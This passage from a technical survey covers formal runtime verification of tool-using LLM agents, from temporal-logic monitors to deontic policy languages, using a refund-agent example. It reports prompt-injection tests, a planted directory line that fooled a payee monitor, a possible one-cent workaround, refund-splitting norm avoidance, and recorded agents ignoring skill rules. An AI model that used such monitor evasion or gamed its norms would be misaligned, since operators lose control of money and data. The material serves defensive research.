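Exactly one verdict applies to any prefix. For trace A, in which the agent does everything right, the states and verdicts are as follows:

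| Call | State afterwards | Approval rule | Email rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | not approved | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| lookup_order | not approved | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| check_policy | not approved | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| get_approval (granted) | approved, nothing owed | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| refund | approved, email owed | permanently satisfied | currently violated |
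| send_email | approved, nothing owed | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |

The approval makes the verdict on the approval rule permanent. The email rule never gets a permanent verdict during the run, because another refund can always require a new email, and another email can always meet that requirement. When the run ends, no more events can follow, so the current verdict becomes final.

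In trace B, the early refund moves the automaton to "violated", and the later approval and email can't move it out. Trace C stops after the refund, so the current violation of the email rule becomes permanent.

A program can work out the verdict for each state in advance by checking whether the state is accepting and whether the automaton can still reach a state of the other kind. The state "approved, email owed" is not accepting, but one email leads to an accepting state, so the violation is only current. No call leads out of "violated", so that violation is permanent. Earlier researchers had colored automaton states this way, and De Giacomo and colleagues proved that the method gives the right verdicts.

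Xiao and colleagues block a call only if it causes a permanent violation of the contract. A refund violates the contract temporarily, until the required email is sent, so a gate that blocked every call that leaves the contract violated would block every refund. An overdue email needs some other treatment, since there is no bad call to block.

### Updating the formula instead of building the automaton

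A single run usually visits only a few of an automaton's states, so building all of them can be a waste. Formula progression avoids this. After each call, the monitor rewrites the formula into the requirement that the rest of the run has to meet. It replaces each predicate about the current call with true or false and applies a rule for each temporal operator. If φ′ is what remains of φ after the current call, then:

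```
F φ      becomes   φ′ ∨ F φ
G φ      becomes   φ′ ∧ G φ
φ W ψ    becomes   ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ W ψ))
```

For F φ, for example, either the current call has dealt with φ, or the rest of the run still has to. On trace A, the refund contract changes like this:

```
start                     (¬refund W granted) ∧ G(refund → F email)
lookup_order              no change
check_policy              no change
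get_approval (granted)    G(refund → F email)
refund                    F email ∧ G(refund → F email)
send_email                G(refund → F email)
```

At the end of the run, the monitor evaluates the remaining formula. Since no more calls will come, F counts as false and G as true, so trace A passes. Trace C fails because `F email` is still unmet. In trace B, the early refund turns the formula into "false". The three formulas in the listing and "false" correspond to the four states of the automaton.

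Xiao and colleagues use progression in their monitor. The work per call depends on the contract and its predicates but not on the length of the trace, which is useful for agents that make hundreds of calls. The monitor reports a permanent violation when the remaining formula simplifies to "false". These reports are always correct, but Xiao and colleagues note that they can come late, because a formula may be impossible to satisfy even though it hasn't simplified to "false".

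This delay could cost the shop money. Suppose the shop adds the ban on outside emails once the agent has read card details. An order lookup returns a card number, the supervisor approves, and the agent pays the refund. The remaining formula contains both `F email` and `G ¬email`. No continuation can satisfy both, but a simplifier that doesn't compare the two parts leaves them as they are, and the refund goes through. A complete automaton for the combined rules would have moved to "violated" at the refund, in time for a gate to block the payment.

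Exact verdicts wouldn't solve the problem if each rule had its own monitor, as in Xiao and colleagues' system. After the refund, the email rule is only currently violated and the card rule is still currently satisfied, so neither monitor reports a permanent violation. Xiao and colleagues check for conflicts beforehand by testing whether all the contracts can hold together, but these two rules pass because a run that never reads card details can satisfy both. The shop could monitor the two rules as a single formula, though this would require a larger automaton, or change one of them so that the shop can always tell the customer about her refund.

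### Rules about what could happen

An LTLf formula is evaluated on one run at a time. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that logics of this kind describe the runs that actually happen, not the ones that are possible. Suppose the shop wants the agent to be able to hand a case to a human at any time. Trace A contains no handover, but we can't tell from it whether the agent could have made one.

Computation tree logic (CTL) can state such a requirement. It describes a tree in which each point branches into all its possible futures, and it adds two quantifiers, A for "on every path" and E for "on some path". The shop's requirement becomes `AG EF handover`, which means that from every point the agent can reach, some path leads to a handover. The agent can satisfy this without ever handing over a case.

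CTL adds little for the recurring patterns. The Specification Patterns website lists CTL versions of them, such as `AG ¬p` for absence, but Dwyer and colleagues note that all these versions express properties of every path. A monitor can instead check each run against the corresponding linear formula.

Dantas and colleagues allow the safety property of an agent's plan to be a formula in LTL, CTL or a probabilistic version of CTL, and evaluate it on the plan's finite trace. This works for LTL. CTL adds a distinction between "every path" and "some path", but the two mean the same thing on a single trace, which has only one path. Using the distinction requires a model of the agent and its tools that shows which calls are possible at each point. Such a model comes with a fixed workflow but not with a language model, which might write almost any call at any time.

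One could assume that the agent may make any call at any point, then add the gate to the model. If no path in that model contains an unapproved refund, the gate prevents such refunds whatever the agent does. Claims that use E are less informative. If the model contains a path to a handover, the gate allows one, but the agent might never choose it or the handover tool might be down.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds limits on probabilities. A shop that can tolerate a few missing emails might write:

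```
AG(refund → P≥0.99 [F email])
```

This requires that, after every refund, there is at least a 99% chance that an email will eventually follow. Checking it requires a list of the possible steps and the probability of each. Xiao and colleagues mention ProbGuard, a system that learns a model of the agent, estimates future risk and intervenes when that risk passes a threshold.

The shop could also count how often an email followed a refund in its past runs. If an email followed 990 of 1,000 refunds, the average rate was 99%, but the rate could be much lower for unusual orders, which the PCTL formula also covers. The estimate may also become inaccurate when the shop switches to another model or edits the agent's instructions. An attacker who hides instructions in a customer's message is trying to change these probabilities, so estimates from ordinary runs may be least reliable during an attack.

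## How can a contract refer to data that appears only during the run?

The approval rule from the last section, `G(refund → O granted)`, checks that the supervisor has approved something, but not what. Take a customer with two orders:

```
D   lookup_order(17)
    get_approval(17, $30)   granted
    refund(18, $90)
    send_email(18)
```

Trace D passes because an approval, a refund and an email occur in the right order, even though the supervisor never approved a refund on order 18. The shop can't solve this with a separate predicate for each order, such as `granted_17`, because it doesn't know the order numbers when it writes the contract.

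First-order temporal logic lets predicates take arguments and adds the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is"). The approval rule becomes:

```
G ∀o ∀m. (refund(o, m) → O granted(o, m))
```

Under the new rule, the supervisor must approve any refund of an amount m on an order o before the agent issues it. In trace D, the refund sets o to 18 and m to $90. No earlier call makes `granted(18, $90)` true, so the trace violates the new rule.

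The same rule has to match both the order and the amount. If the shop checked them with separate rules, an agent with approvals for $30 on order 17 and $90 on order 18 could pay $90 on order 17 without breaking either rule.

Variables also repair two weaknesses of the earlier formulas. A single email at the end of the run used to satisfy the email rule for every refund, but `G ∀o. (refund(o) → F email(o))` requires an email about each refunded order. (This and the next formula leave out the amounts.) And the rule that each approval covers only one refund used to reject an agent that collected two approvals before paying both refunds. With a variable, it accepts this agent if the refunds are for different orders:

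```
G ∀o. (refund(o) → Y(¬refund(o) S granted(o)))
```

Two approved part-refunds on the same order would still need something to tell them apart, such as an approval number.

### Time limits, counts and totals

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds time limits to the operators. If approvals expire after an hour, the shop can replace `O` with `O[0,1h]`, meaning "at some point in the last hour". It can also give the email a deadline by writing `F[0,24h] email(o)`. A missing email then becomes a permanent violation after 24 hours, even if the run continues. The monitor needs its own clock to detect a missed deadline, because an agent that has stopped makes no further calls.

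*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests three timed rules with MonPoly, an existing monitor for this logic. One rule allows a data export only within 24 hours of consent. MonPoly passed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. Another rule flags the third time an agent operates a device within six hours. Kekatos and colleagues wrote the test logs themselves, so the tests show what the language can express but not how well such rules work on real agents.

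First-order logic can state a small fixed limit, such as "no three different refunds on one order", but it can't add up amounts. Some versions of MFOTL therefore include aggregation operators, which count or sum the values that match a condition. In informal notation, a limit on the total refund per order is:

```
G ∀o. (sum of m over all refund(o, m) so far) ≤ 100
```

This stops the agent from splitting a $300 refund into three payments of $100. The shop could also require that the number of refunds on an order never exceed the number of approvals, a requirement that LTLf can't express.

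### What the monitor has to remember

The four-state automaton from the last section is no longer enough, because each order now has its own status: not approved, approved with nothing owed, or approved with an email owed. Ten orders have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations of statuses, not counting violations. A monitor can avoid building all these states by keeping a table with one row per order, but the table grows with the number of orders, while an ordinary LTLf monitor's memory has a fixed limit.

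Time limits can keep the table small, because the monitor can delete an approval once it expires. The monitor needs only one number per order to keep a total over the whole run, but for a total over the last 24 hours it must store each payment and its time so that it can subtract old payments later.

Checking a call is fast if the rule looks for equal values, since the monitor can look up the matching row directly. Other comparisons may take longer. To enforce "no refund within $1 of an earlier refund", a simple monitor would compare each refund with all the earlier ones, which takes 19,900 comparisons for 200 refunds. The time this takes is still negligible compared with the seconds a language model takes to write a call.

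Negation can cause a worse problem. `¬O granted(o, m)` is true of infinitely many pairs of orders and amounts, and no monitor can list them all. MonPoly therefore accepts only formulas in which some other part limits the values. It looks for violations of the approval rule, which have this form:

```
refund(o, m) ∧ ¬O granted(o, m)
```

The refund call supplies one order and one amount, so MonPoly only has to check whether that pair is missing from the approvals.

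Analyzing the rules before the run also becomes harder. Unlike with LTLf, no program can determine for every first-order formula whether some trace satisfies it. The shop may therefore have no general way to check whether its rules conflict.

### Naming the call at fault

Many agents now use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools, often from third parties. A skill's documentation might require the agent to validate a file before using it, although the file doesn't exist until the agent creates it. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) presents a system that enforces such rules.

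VIGIL first turns every call into a typed event, which records the action, its named arguments, whether it succeeded and a limited extract of the output. An agent can read a file with a shell command or a dedicated tool, and VIGIL records the same type of event for both. A rule selects events by their properties and relates them through one of six temporal forms, which include the absence, precedence and response patterns from the last section. If the same variable appears in the descriptions of two events, their values have to match. The approval rule, without amounts, would look roughly like this:

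```
prec( action = refund ∧ order = x,
      action = get_approval ∧ output ~ "granted" ∧ order = x )
```

It allows the first kind of event only after the second.

In the paper's main example, taken from a recorded run, an agent processed dashcam video for a self-driving system. The agent estimated the camera's motion, used the estimate to find moving objects, and then validated the result. The run would satisfy a rule that requires validation before the agent hands over the final result, but VIGIL flags it because the agent did not validate the motion estimate before using it.

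VIGIL checks a rule by writing it out for the events in the trace. For the refund in trace D, which is the third event, the approval rule becomes:

```
event 1 is a granted approval for order 18, or
event 2 is a granted approval for order 18
```

VIGIL passes this requirement and the recorded facts to an SMT solver. The facts contradict the requirement because event 1 is a lookup and event 2 approves order 17. The solver then returns a smallest set of requirements that conflicts with the facts. Each requirement belongs to one event, so this set identifies the offending call, which Li and colleagues call the witness. Here the witness is the refund on order 18, which VIGIL can block before any money moves. VIGIL checks open obligations, such as an email that has not been sent, only at the end of the run.

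This method assumes that the trace is complete. If the supervisor approved order 18 by phone, VIGIL would still block the refund.

The trace fixes every value, so an ordinary program could go through the events and find the same violation without a solver. On average, the check took 0.27 seconds per trace, while a language model took 4.05 seconds to translate the skill's documentation into rules. Li and colleagues suggest saving the translated rules for reuse.

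The evaluation of VIGIL used 152 labeled runs, 72 with violations and 80 without. It compared VIGIL with AgentSpec and Progent, the per-call systems described earlier, and with a language model that judged the whole trace.

| System | Violations caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |

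VIGIL therefore caught 95.8% of the violations (its recall), and 89.6% of its alerts were correct (its precision). The comparison favors VIGIL because most violations in this set depend on earlier calls or matching values. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL caught 298 violations and AgentSpec caught 290.

When Li and colleagues removed the step that extracts arguments from commands and scripts, recall fell to 63.9%, which is better evidence of the value of data. VIGIL's remaining errors came partly from actions hidden inside scripts and partly from bad translations. In one case, the documentation restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translated rule left out "bulk", so it flagged a change to a single event.

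Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 executions of deployed skills, with harmless stand-ins for external command-line tools. It raised 44 alerts, and 34 of the flagged runs contained violations. In one, Databricks' documentation told the agent to stop if its command-line tool was older than version 0.292.0. The version check didn't return the required result, but the agent continued. In another, NVIDIA's skills set no limit on retries, and the agent kept resubmitting GPU jobs after failures. NVIDIA acknowledged this gap in the skills' rules. Runs without an alert may also contain violations, so 34 is at best a minimum.

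### When the trace lacks the facts

Rules with variables need data that many traces don't contain. Kekatos and colleagues found this when they replayed recorded attacks from AgentDojo and STAC through MonPoly, without running an agent. STAC is a benchmark in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one.

The first set had five general rules, each requiring approval before one type of action: destroying data, disabling a protection, committing money, sending data out, or operating a device. On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, these rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also 36 of the 123 runs without an attack (29.3%). On STAC, they flagged 347 of 483 attacks (71.8%). STAC has no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

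Temporal logic contributed almost nothing to these results. AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals because the user writes one message at the start and has no chance to approve anything later. A rule against unapproved transfers therefore flags every transfer, and as Kekatos and colleagues note, a list of keywords would do the same.

The traces contain payees and email recipients, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote two narrower rules. The first flags a transfer only if the payee did not appear earlier in the account data as a sender or recipient. The second flags an email only if the recipient did not appear earlier among the contacts or calendar participants.

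| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any export of data | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

There were only 25 harmless banking runs, so the drop from 44% to 24% means false alarms fell from 11 to 6. Across 700 harmless banking runs with various models, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms. It couldn't add any, because it flags only transfers that the general rule also flags.

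An attacker can exploit the search for known payees. Kekatos and colleagues inserted a line into the agent's reading material that presented the attacker's account as an ordinary directory entry. This removed the alert in 94% of the flagged banking runs and 99% of the flagged email runs. They then changed the rules to accept a name only if it came from the response to a lookup the agent had made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the rules flagged the same number of attacks and the same number of harmless runs as before.

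The new version still relies on the tool that answers the lookup. It also counts past senders as known payees, so an attacker might get around it by first sending the victim one cent.

Benchmarks could record much more of what such rules need. In τ-bench, another customer-service benchmark, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs include the user's permission before the agent changes anything. But τ-bench has no attacks to detect, and none of the three attack datasets that Kekatos and colleagues examined has timestamps. One of these datasets, R-Judge, also includes many cases where the harm is in what a text means, such as unsafe advice. On R-Judge, the five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, and better records of approvals would not help much.

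### Where data may travel

A rule about order can ban outside emails after the agent has read a confidential file, but the ban applies whether or not an email contains anything from that file. Information-flow rules instead restrict where data may go. The system labels data as, for example, confidential or untrusted, and anything derived from the data gets the same labels. The system checks these labels before an action such as sending an email.

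*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier defenses of this general kind. Fides tracks labels for confidentiality and integrity (whether the source can be trusted) while the agent runs. CaMeL changes the agent's architecture to separate data from instructions, and Li and colleagues group it with systems that limit what untrusted content can influence.

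Palumbo and colleagues' own system, PCAS, which a later version of the paper calls FORGE, records a graph of which events depend on which others. Its rules are in a language based on Datalog, in which a program derives new facts from known ones. Two rules define dependence:

```
Depends(later, earlier) :- Edge(earlier, later).
Depends(later, earlier) :- Depends(later, middle), Edge(earlier, middle).
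```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the comma means "and". The first rule covers direct dependence. The second uses `Depends` in its own definition, so it can follow a chain of any length, such as from a file to a summary to an email. A first-order formula over only the direct links can follow chains only up to some fixed length. Datalog evaluation also always ends, in time polynomial in the amount of data.

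One PCAS policy blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted and sensitive data. To test it, Palumbo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a file with hidden instructions to send secret merger plans to an outside address. The agent sent the plans in all five trials when it had only a warning in its prompt, but in none when the policy was applied. It still completed a harmless email task every time under the policy. The test was small and used a single attack on an old model.

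Another test of PCAS used six customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, chosen because they tempt agents to break rules. Across three models, PCAS raised the number of successful trials from 43 to 84 out of 90. Many of these rules didn't need chains of dependence, though. For example, one required refunds to go to the original payment method, which a first-order rule could state by comparing the refund with an earlier order lookup.

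With only one agent, even the email policy is close to a rule about order. PCAS can't look inside the model to find out which parts of the conversation influenced an action, so it usually treats the action as depending on everything the agent has read so far. The policy then amounts to:

```
G(outside_email → ¬(O read_untrusted ∧ O read_sensitive))
```

The graph becomes more useful with several agents. Suppose one agent reads card details and passes a summary to a second agent, which then tries to send an email, while a third writes an unrelated newsletter. A rule about the order of events would miss the second agent's connection to the card details if each agent had its own trace, and would block the newsletter too if they all shared one. PCAS can use the graph to block the second agent's email and allow the newsletter.

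A rule about order can also express requirements that a PCAS policy can't. Palumbo and colleagues define a policy as a decision about a proposed action, based on the events that the action depends on. So such a policy, like one in Cedar, can't require an email after a refund. It can also miss a withdrawn approval. If the supervisor's withdrawal hasn't reached the agent, the refund depends on the approval but not on the withdrawal. A monitor with a single ordered trace would find the withdrawal and could block the refund.

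The refund agent may need both kinds of rule. It reads a customer's message, which is untrusted, and her order, which is sensitive, and then has to email her at an outside address, so the PCAS email policy would block every confirmation. The shop could add an exception for the address that `lookup_order` returned for the refunded order, but checking that address requires matching values across calls. The email could still contain another customer's card number. To catch that, the shop would have to track labels on the text itself instead of on everything the agent has read.

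## How are permissions, duties and exceptions expressed?

A plain list of bans leaves out the exceptions in a company policy, such as one for the customer's own address. It also leaves out the policy's explicit permissions, the duties attached to them, the cases where those duties are waived, and what to do after a breach. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

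The modern field began with Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951. Its benchmark system, standard deontic logic, has one basic operator, OB, for "it is obligatory that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* defines the other notions from it:

```
IM p  =  OB ¬p              p is forbidden ("impermissible")
PE p  =  ¬OB ¬p             p is permitted
OP p  =  ¬OB p ∧ ¬OB ¬p     p is optional
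```

In the usual semantics, a possible world is acceptable if nobody breaks an obligation in it. Something is obligatory if it is true in all acceptable worlds, permitted if it is true in at least one, and forbidden if it is true in none. For the shop, we can treat the traces in the contract K as the acceptable worlds. An email after a refund is then obligatory, an unapproved refund is forbidden, and a call to `check_policy` is optional.

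Two axioms matter for what follows. If OB(p → q) and OB p are both true, then so is OB q. OB p also rules out OB ¬p, so obligations can't conflict. The logic deliberately has no axiom that takes us from OB p to p, because people and agents sometimes fail to do what they ought to do.

### Explicit permission

By the definition above, anything the rules don't forbid is permitted. Philosophers call this weak permission, and call a permission strong if a rule explicitly grants it. The refund agent has only weak permission to browse a stranger's orders. Standard deontic logic has no separate operator for strong permission, so it can't record the difference.

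*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) expresses weak permission in answer set programming, a language for rules and exceptions with two kinds of negation. One means that the program can prove a statement false, and the other means only that it can't prove the statement true. An action is permitted if the program can't prove that it is forbidden, so if someone forgets to write a ban, the action is permitted.

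A strong permission can create an exception to a ban. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) translated the written policies of the Asian Institute of Technology into machine-readable rules and found 308 obligations, 75 permissions and 60 prohibitions. No record can violate a permission, so the system reports permissions only for information. Yet one permission, which lets students live off campus from the second semester, also suggests that they may not do so in the first, although the rule doesn't state that ban.

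### What the agent owes after a breach

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only once someone has broken another obligation. In 1963, Roderick Chisholm showed how hard it is to formalize one:

1. Jones ought to go to the aid of his neighbors.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

These statements seem consistent, but standard deontic logic derives a contradiction from them. The same thing happens to the shop. Suppose the software that checks refunds fails for a few minutes, and the agent pays $30 on order 17 without approval. The shop wants the agent to report this to the supervisor, but it doesn't want incident reports when nothing has gone wrong. Let u mean that the agent makes an unapproved refund, and r that it files a report:

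```
1.  OB ¬u           The agent makes no unapproved refund.
2.  OB(¬u → ¬r)     If it makes none, it files no report.
3.  u → OB r        If it makes one, it must file a report.
4.  u               It made one.
```

Lines 1 and 2 together give OB ¬r, and lines 3 and 4 give OB r. So the agent must both file a report and not file one, which the second axiom rules out.

Dropping that axiom doesn't help much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that both duties still follow in the remaining logic, and that two conflicting duties imply that everything is obligatory. The agent would then have to refund every customer.

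If we instead rewrite line 3 as OB(u → r), the contradiction disappears, but the new line already follows from line 1. So does OB(u → s) for any s, including "the agent makes a second unapproved refund". The acceptable worlds contain no unapproved refunds, so we can't use them to determine what should follow one.

Sets of traces have the same problem. Let K₃ be the set of traces in which a report follows every unapproved refund. Every trace in K₁, the set for the approval rule, also belongs to K₃, because it has no unapproved refund to report. The intersection K₁ ∩ K₃ is therefore just K₁, and adding the repair rule to the contract changes nothing. Here is a run in which the agent does report its mistake:

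```
E   lookup_order(17)
    refund(17, $30)
    send_email(17)
    send_email(supervisor)      reports the unapproved refund
```

The contract rejects trace E with or without its last call, because the early refund has already made the violation permanent. A gate that refused every call after which the contract is permanently violated would refuse even the report.

### Conditional, defeasible and dynamic logics

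Dyadic deontic logic has an operator for conditional duties. OB(r | u) means that a report, r, is obligatory given an unapproved refund, u. A common version of the logic ranks situations from better to worse. The best situations overall contain neither an unapproved refund nor a report, but the best of those with an unapproved refund also contain a report. The duty to avoid unapproved refunds and the duty to report them can therefore both hold without contradiction.

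To apply a conditional duty, a monitor has to conclude from OB(r | u) and u that the agent now owes a report, a step known as factual detachment. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) notes that logics based on such rankings have difficulty with this step. José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed in 2002 to allow it once the condition is fixed, and they count what a person has decided to do as fixed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes duties too easy to escape, since someone who has merely decided to break a promise can still keep it. Similarly, an agent that plans an unapproved refund doesn't owe a report yet, because it can still refrain from the refund. A monitor can account for this by waiting until the call executes before concluding that a report is due.

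In a defeasible logic, later information can override a conclusion. In Daniel Bonevac's 1998 version, once the agent has made the unapproved refund, the duty to report follows and the duty not to report no longer does. It is doubtful, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this captures the difference between a broken duty and an overridden one. If the shop exempts refunds under $10 from approval, the exemption overrides the approval rule, and an agent that refunds $8 without asking has done nothing wrong. The $30 refund on order 17 broke the approval rule, which still applied.

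Defeasible logic is a better fit for true exceptions. Kaewsawee and colleagues call it the established response to waivers and similar clauses, which standard deontic logic handles awkwardly. Their own system does not use defeasible reasoning and only records which rules override others. It recorded 12 such relations among the 443 rules.

An agent can also exploit exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) studies "norm avoidance", in which a learning agent games its norms, for instance by creating conditions where a norm no longer applies. The refund agent could do this by splitting a $30 refund into four payments of $7.50.

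A third approach, dynamic deontic logic, attaches duties to actions. In the version that John-Jules Meyer proposed in 1988, an action is forbidden if performing it leads to a state marked V, for violation. Under the repair rule, an unapproved refund then leads to a state in which a report is obligatory. The duty to report and the ban on unapproved refunds belong to different states, so they don't conflict.

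But in Meyer's logic, V never goes away, much like the "violated" state of the refund contract's automaton. After one forbidden action, every further action is therefore forbidden, including the report. If each rule had its own marker, the report would not remove the first violation, but hiding the refund would add a second.

Engesser and Ciabattoni do something similar by giving each norm a weight. The agent chooses the decision with the lowest total weight of violations. Suppose an unapproved refund weighs 10 and a missing report weighs 5. Trace E then scores 10, the same run without the report scores 15, and a compliant run scores 0. So even after an unapproved refund, the agent still has a reason to file the report. The drawback is that the agent can break any rule if doing so avoids violations that weigh more. If a late email weighs 6, an agent could justify an unapproved refund that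 prevented two late emails, which the shop probably didn't intend.

### From trigger to repair

An obligation also changes over time. Here is what can happen to the duty to email the customer about order 17:

| Stage | For the email about order 17 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent issues the refund, so it now owes the customer an email. |
| Deadline | The agent has 24 hours. |
| Discharge | The agent sends the email in time. |
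| Waiver | The customer has asked the shop not to contact her, so the agent no longer owes the email. |
| Violation | The 24 hours pass without an email or a waiver. |
| Repair | The agent must send the email late and tell the supervisor within an hour. |

Discharge and waiver both end the duty without a breach, but the shop may want to count them separately, because a sudden rise in waivers could mean the agent has found a way around the rule. The contract should also specify whether a waiver that arrives after the deadline erases the violation.

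It isn't always clear when a duty has been discharged. A successful `send_email` call shows that the mail server accepted the message, not that the customer got it. Joshi and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest that the recipient's system issue a signed receipt. Software could store the receipt with the duty and list every duty from the past month with its deadline and proof of discharge. Signed receipts would work for a report to a regulator or a security office, but a customer's email provider is unlikely to sign them for a shop.

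### AgenticRei

Joshi and colleagues built a prototype, AgenticRei, that handles much of this cycle. It uses an older policy language called Rei, which has permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, the last of which release the agent from an obligation. In simplified notation rather than Rei's own syntax, the shop's policy might be:

```
ban            refund
permission     refund, with an approval signed by the supervisor
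  duty         email the customer within 24 hours
dispensation   that email, if she has asked for no contact

priority       the permission overrides the ban
               the dispensation overrides the duty
default        deny
```

AgenticRei intercepts each tool call or message to another agent and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource. It also discards credentials from issuers the policy doesn't trust. A rule engine then permits the call, prohibits it or denies it by default. The call also fails if the engine crashes or times out.

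An approved refund matches both the ban and the permission, and the priority rule lets it through. AgenticRei registers the duty before the tool's result reaches the model, then adds a reminder of the duty to that result. If the duty isn't performed by the deadline, AgenticRei alerts someone. The duty is therefore registered whatever the model does, but AgenticRei still relies on the model to perform it, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. None of their examples includes a duty triggered by a violation, so the alert is the closest thing to a repair rule.

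The priority rule names the two rules it ranks. The shop doesn't have to write the exception for approved refunds into the ban itself, as it would in Cedar, and it could let a higher authority decide which priorities are valid.

Rei can also apply a rule to a whole class of data. In one example, a ban on reading protected health information covers treatment plans and genetic test results because a separate vocabulary file lists them as subclasses. When someone adds another subclass to the file, the ban covers it too. This saves work, but the protection depends on whoever maintains the file.

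The most elaborate example is a policy for a payments agent, which may not make high-value payments on its own but may make them with signed approval from the treasury. The payment then creates a duty to file a report with the US financial-crime authority within 15 days, unless the other party is exempt. The printed policy's only permission requires treasury approval but doesn't check whether the payment is high-value. Because the default is to deny, the policy on its own also blocks small payments that lack approval, and it applies the filing duty to small payments that have it. Running the example on a few ordinary payments would have revealed this gap.

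Joshi and colleagues measured only speed. In preliminary tests on one machine, a decision took less than 10 milliseconds, most of it communication between programs. That is easily fast enough, but speed wasn't the main doubt about such a system. They don't report how often agents perform their duties after a reminder, or how well the system withstands attacks. The prototype checks that a credential names a trusted issuer but doesn't verify the signature, and its connection to production agent software is unfinished.

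### What XACML already had

The AgenticRei abstract claims that XACML, Rego and Cedar cover only permission and prohibition. This is wrong for XACML, an older access-control language. The XACML 3.0 standard from OASIS, an industry standards body, lets policy writers attach obligations to a rule, a policy or a set of policies. The software that enforces a decision must deny access unless it can interpret and carry out all the obligations. The OASIS draft of version 4.0 keeps obligations but merges them with optional advice into a single "notice" element.

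Joshi and colleagues do mention these obligations later in their paper, where they make the narrower claim that XACML addresses them to the enforcement software and doesn't manage their life cycle. This is fair, since in the standard's model the enforcement software fulfills the obligations and then grants access. A reply in the 2012 OASIS mailing-list thread *XACML 3.0 Obligations* adds that the component that made the decision never learns whether the enforcement software could comply. The standard also leaves the meaning of each obligation to an agreement between the policy's author and the enforcement software.

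XACML would therefore suit a duty such as "log every refund", which a gateway can carry out before it lets the call through. It suits the duty to email the customer less well, because the agent has to write the email after the refund, and somebody has to notice if it doesn't.

The paper's contrast on conflicting rules also needs some qualification. XACML offers several methods for combining rules, such as letting any denial win, letting any permission win or using the first applicable rule. Each method applies to a whole group of rules, whereas Rei can give one named rule priority over another.

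The Open Digital Rights Language, a web standard for terms of use, is closer to Rei. According to Joshi and colleagues, it defines duties but doesn't specify how to enforce them or track them over time.

### Doing without deontic operators

A skeptic might reply that temporal logic can already express all this if the monitor treats a violation as one more event. In the formulas below, O is again the temporal operator "once", and `report` is an email to the supervisor about the refund:

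```
unapproved  =  refund ∧ ¬O granted

G ¬unapproved                    no unapproved refund
G(unapproved → F report)         a report follows every unapproved refund
G(report → O unapproved)         no report without an unapproved refund
```

These are the first three lines of the shop's version of Chisholm's puzzle. The fourth line, the breach itself, is now simply an event in the trace. If the shop monitors each formula separately, it gets the distinctions it wanted:

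| Run | Approval rule | Repair rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trace A (approved refund) | kept | kept |
| Trace E (unapproved and reported) | broken | kept |
| Trace E without the report | broken | broken |

The formulas don't contradict each other, because they describe what happens in the run and don't derive duties from one another. The shop must keep them separate, though, since one unapproved refund, reported or not, would break a combined formula. It also has to decide that a reported breach is better than a hidden one, because the formulas don't include that ranking. Dyadic logic builds it into its semantics.

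Deadlines and waivers work too. With variables and time limits, the email rule becomes:

```
G ∀o. (refund(o) → O waived(o) ∨ F[0,24h] (email(o) ∨ waived(o)))
```

If 24 hours pass without an email or a waiver, the monitor can add an event `late(o)` to the trace, and another rule can require a report within an hour of that event.

Joshi and colleagues object that because Rego and Cedar have no construct for obligations, policy writers have to write separate rules that check for earlier events and chain them together by hand. This objection is weaker against temporal logic, whose operators handle much of the chaining. Some evidence from deontic logic itself also supports the skeptic. Meyer defines prohibition through a violation marker, and Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that reasoning about duties in the basic version of their logic, which leaves out beliefs, reduces to ordinary propositional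 logic.

So the skeptic is right about the repair example, and a monitor probably doesn't need deontic operators to check a run. The operators are more useful to the people who maintain the rules. The email formula combines the duty with its waiver, so nobody can tell from it which part is the duty, which is the exception, or who authorized either. If the policy labels its permissions, software could also find any that a new ban contradicts and ask the shop which rule should take precedence. Rei has the necessary labels but, according to Joshi and colleagues, still can't perform this check.

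## How does a contract divide responsibility between the agent and its environment?

The rules so far apply only to the agent, but a refund can go wrong even if the agent follows them. Suppose a bug makes the approval service return "granted" for an order that the shop's policy excludes. The agent pays the refund and emails the customer, as both requirements allow, and the shop loses money. To hold the service responsible, the shop needs a contract that also states what the agent may rely on.

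### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

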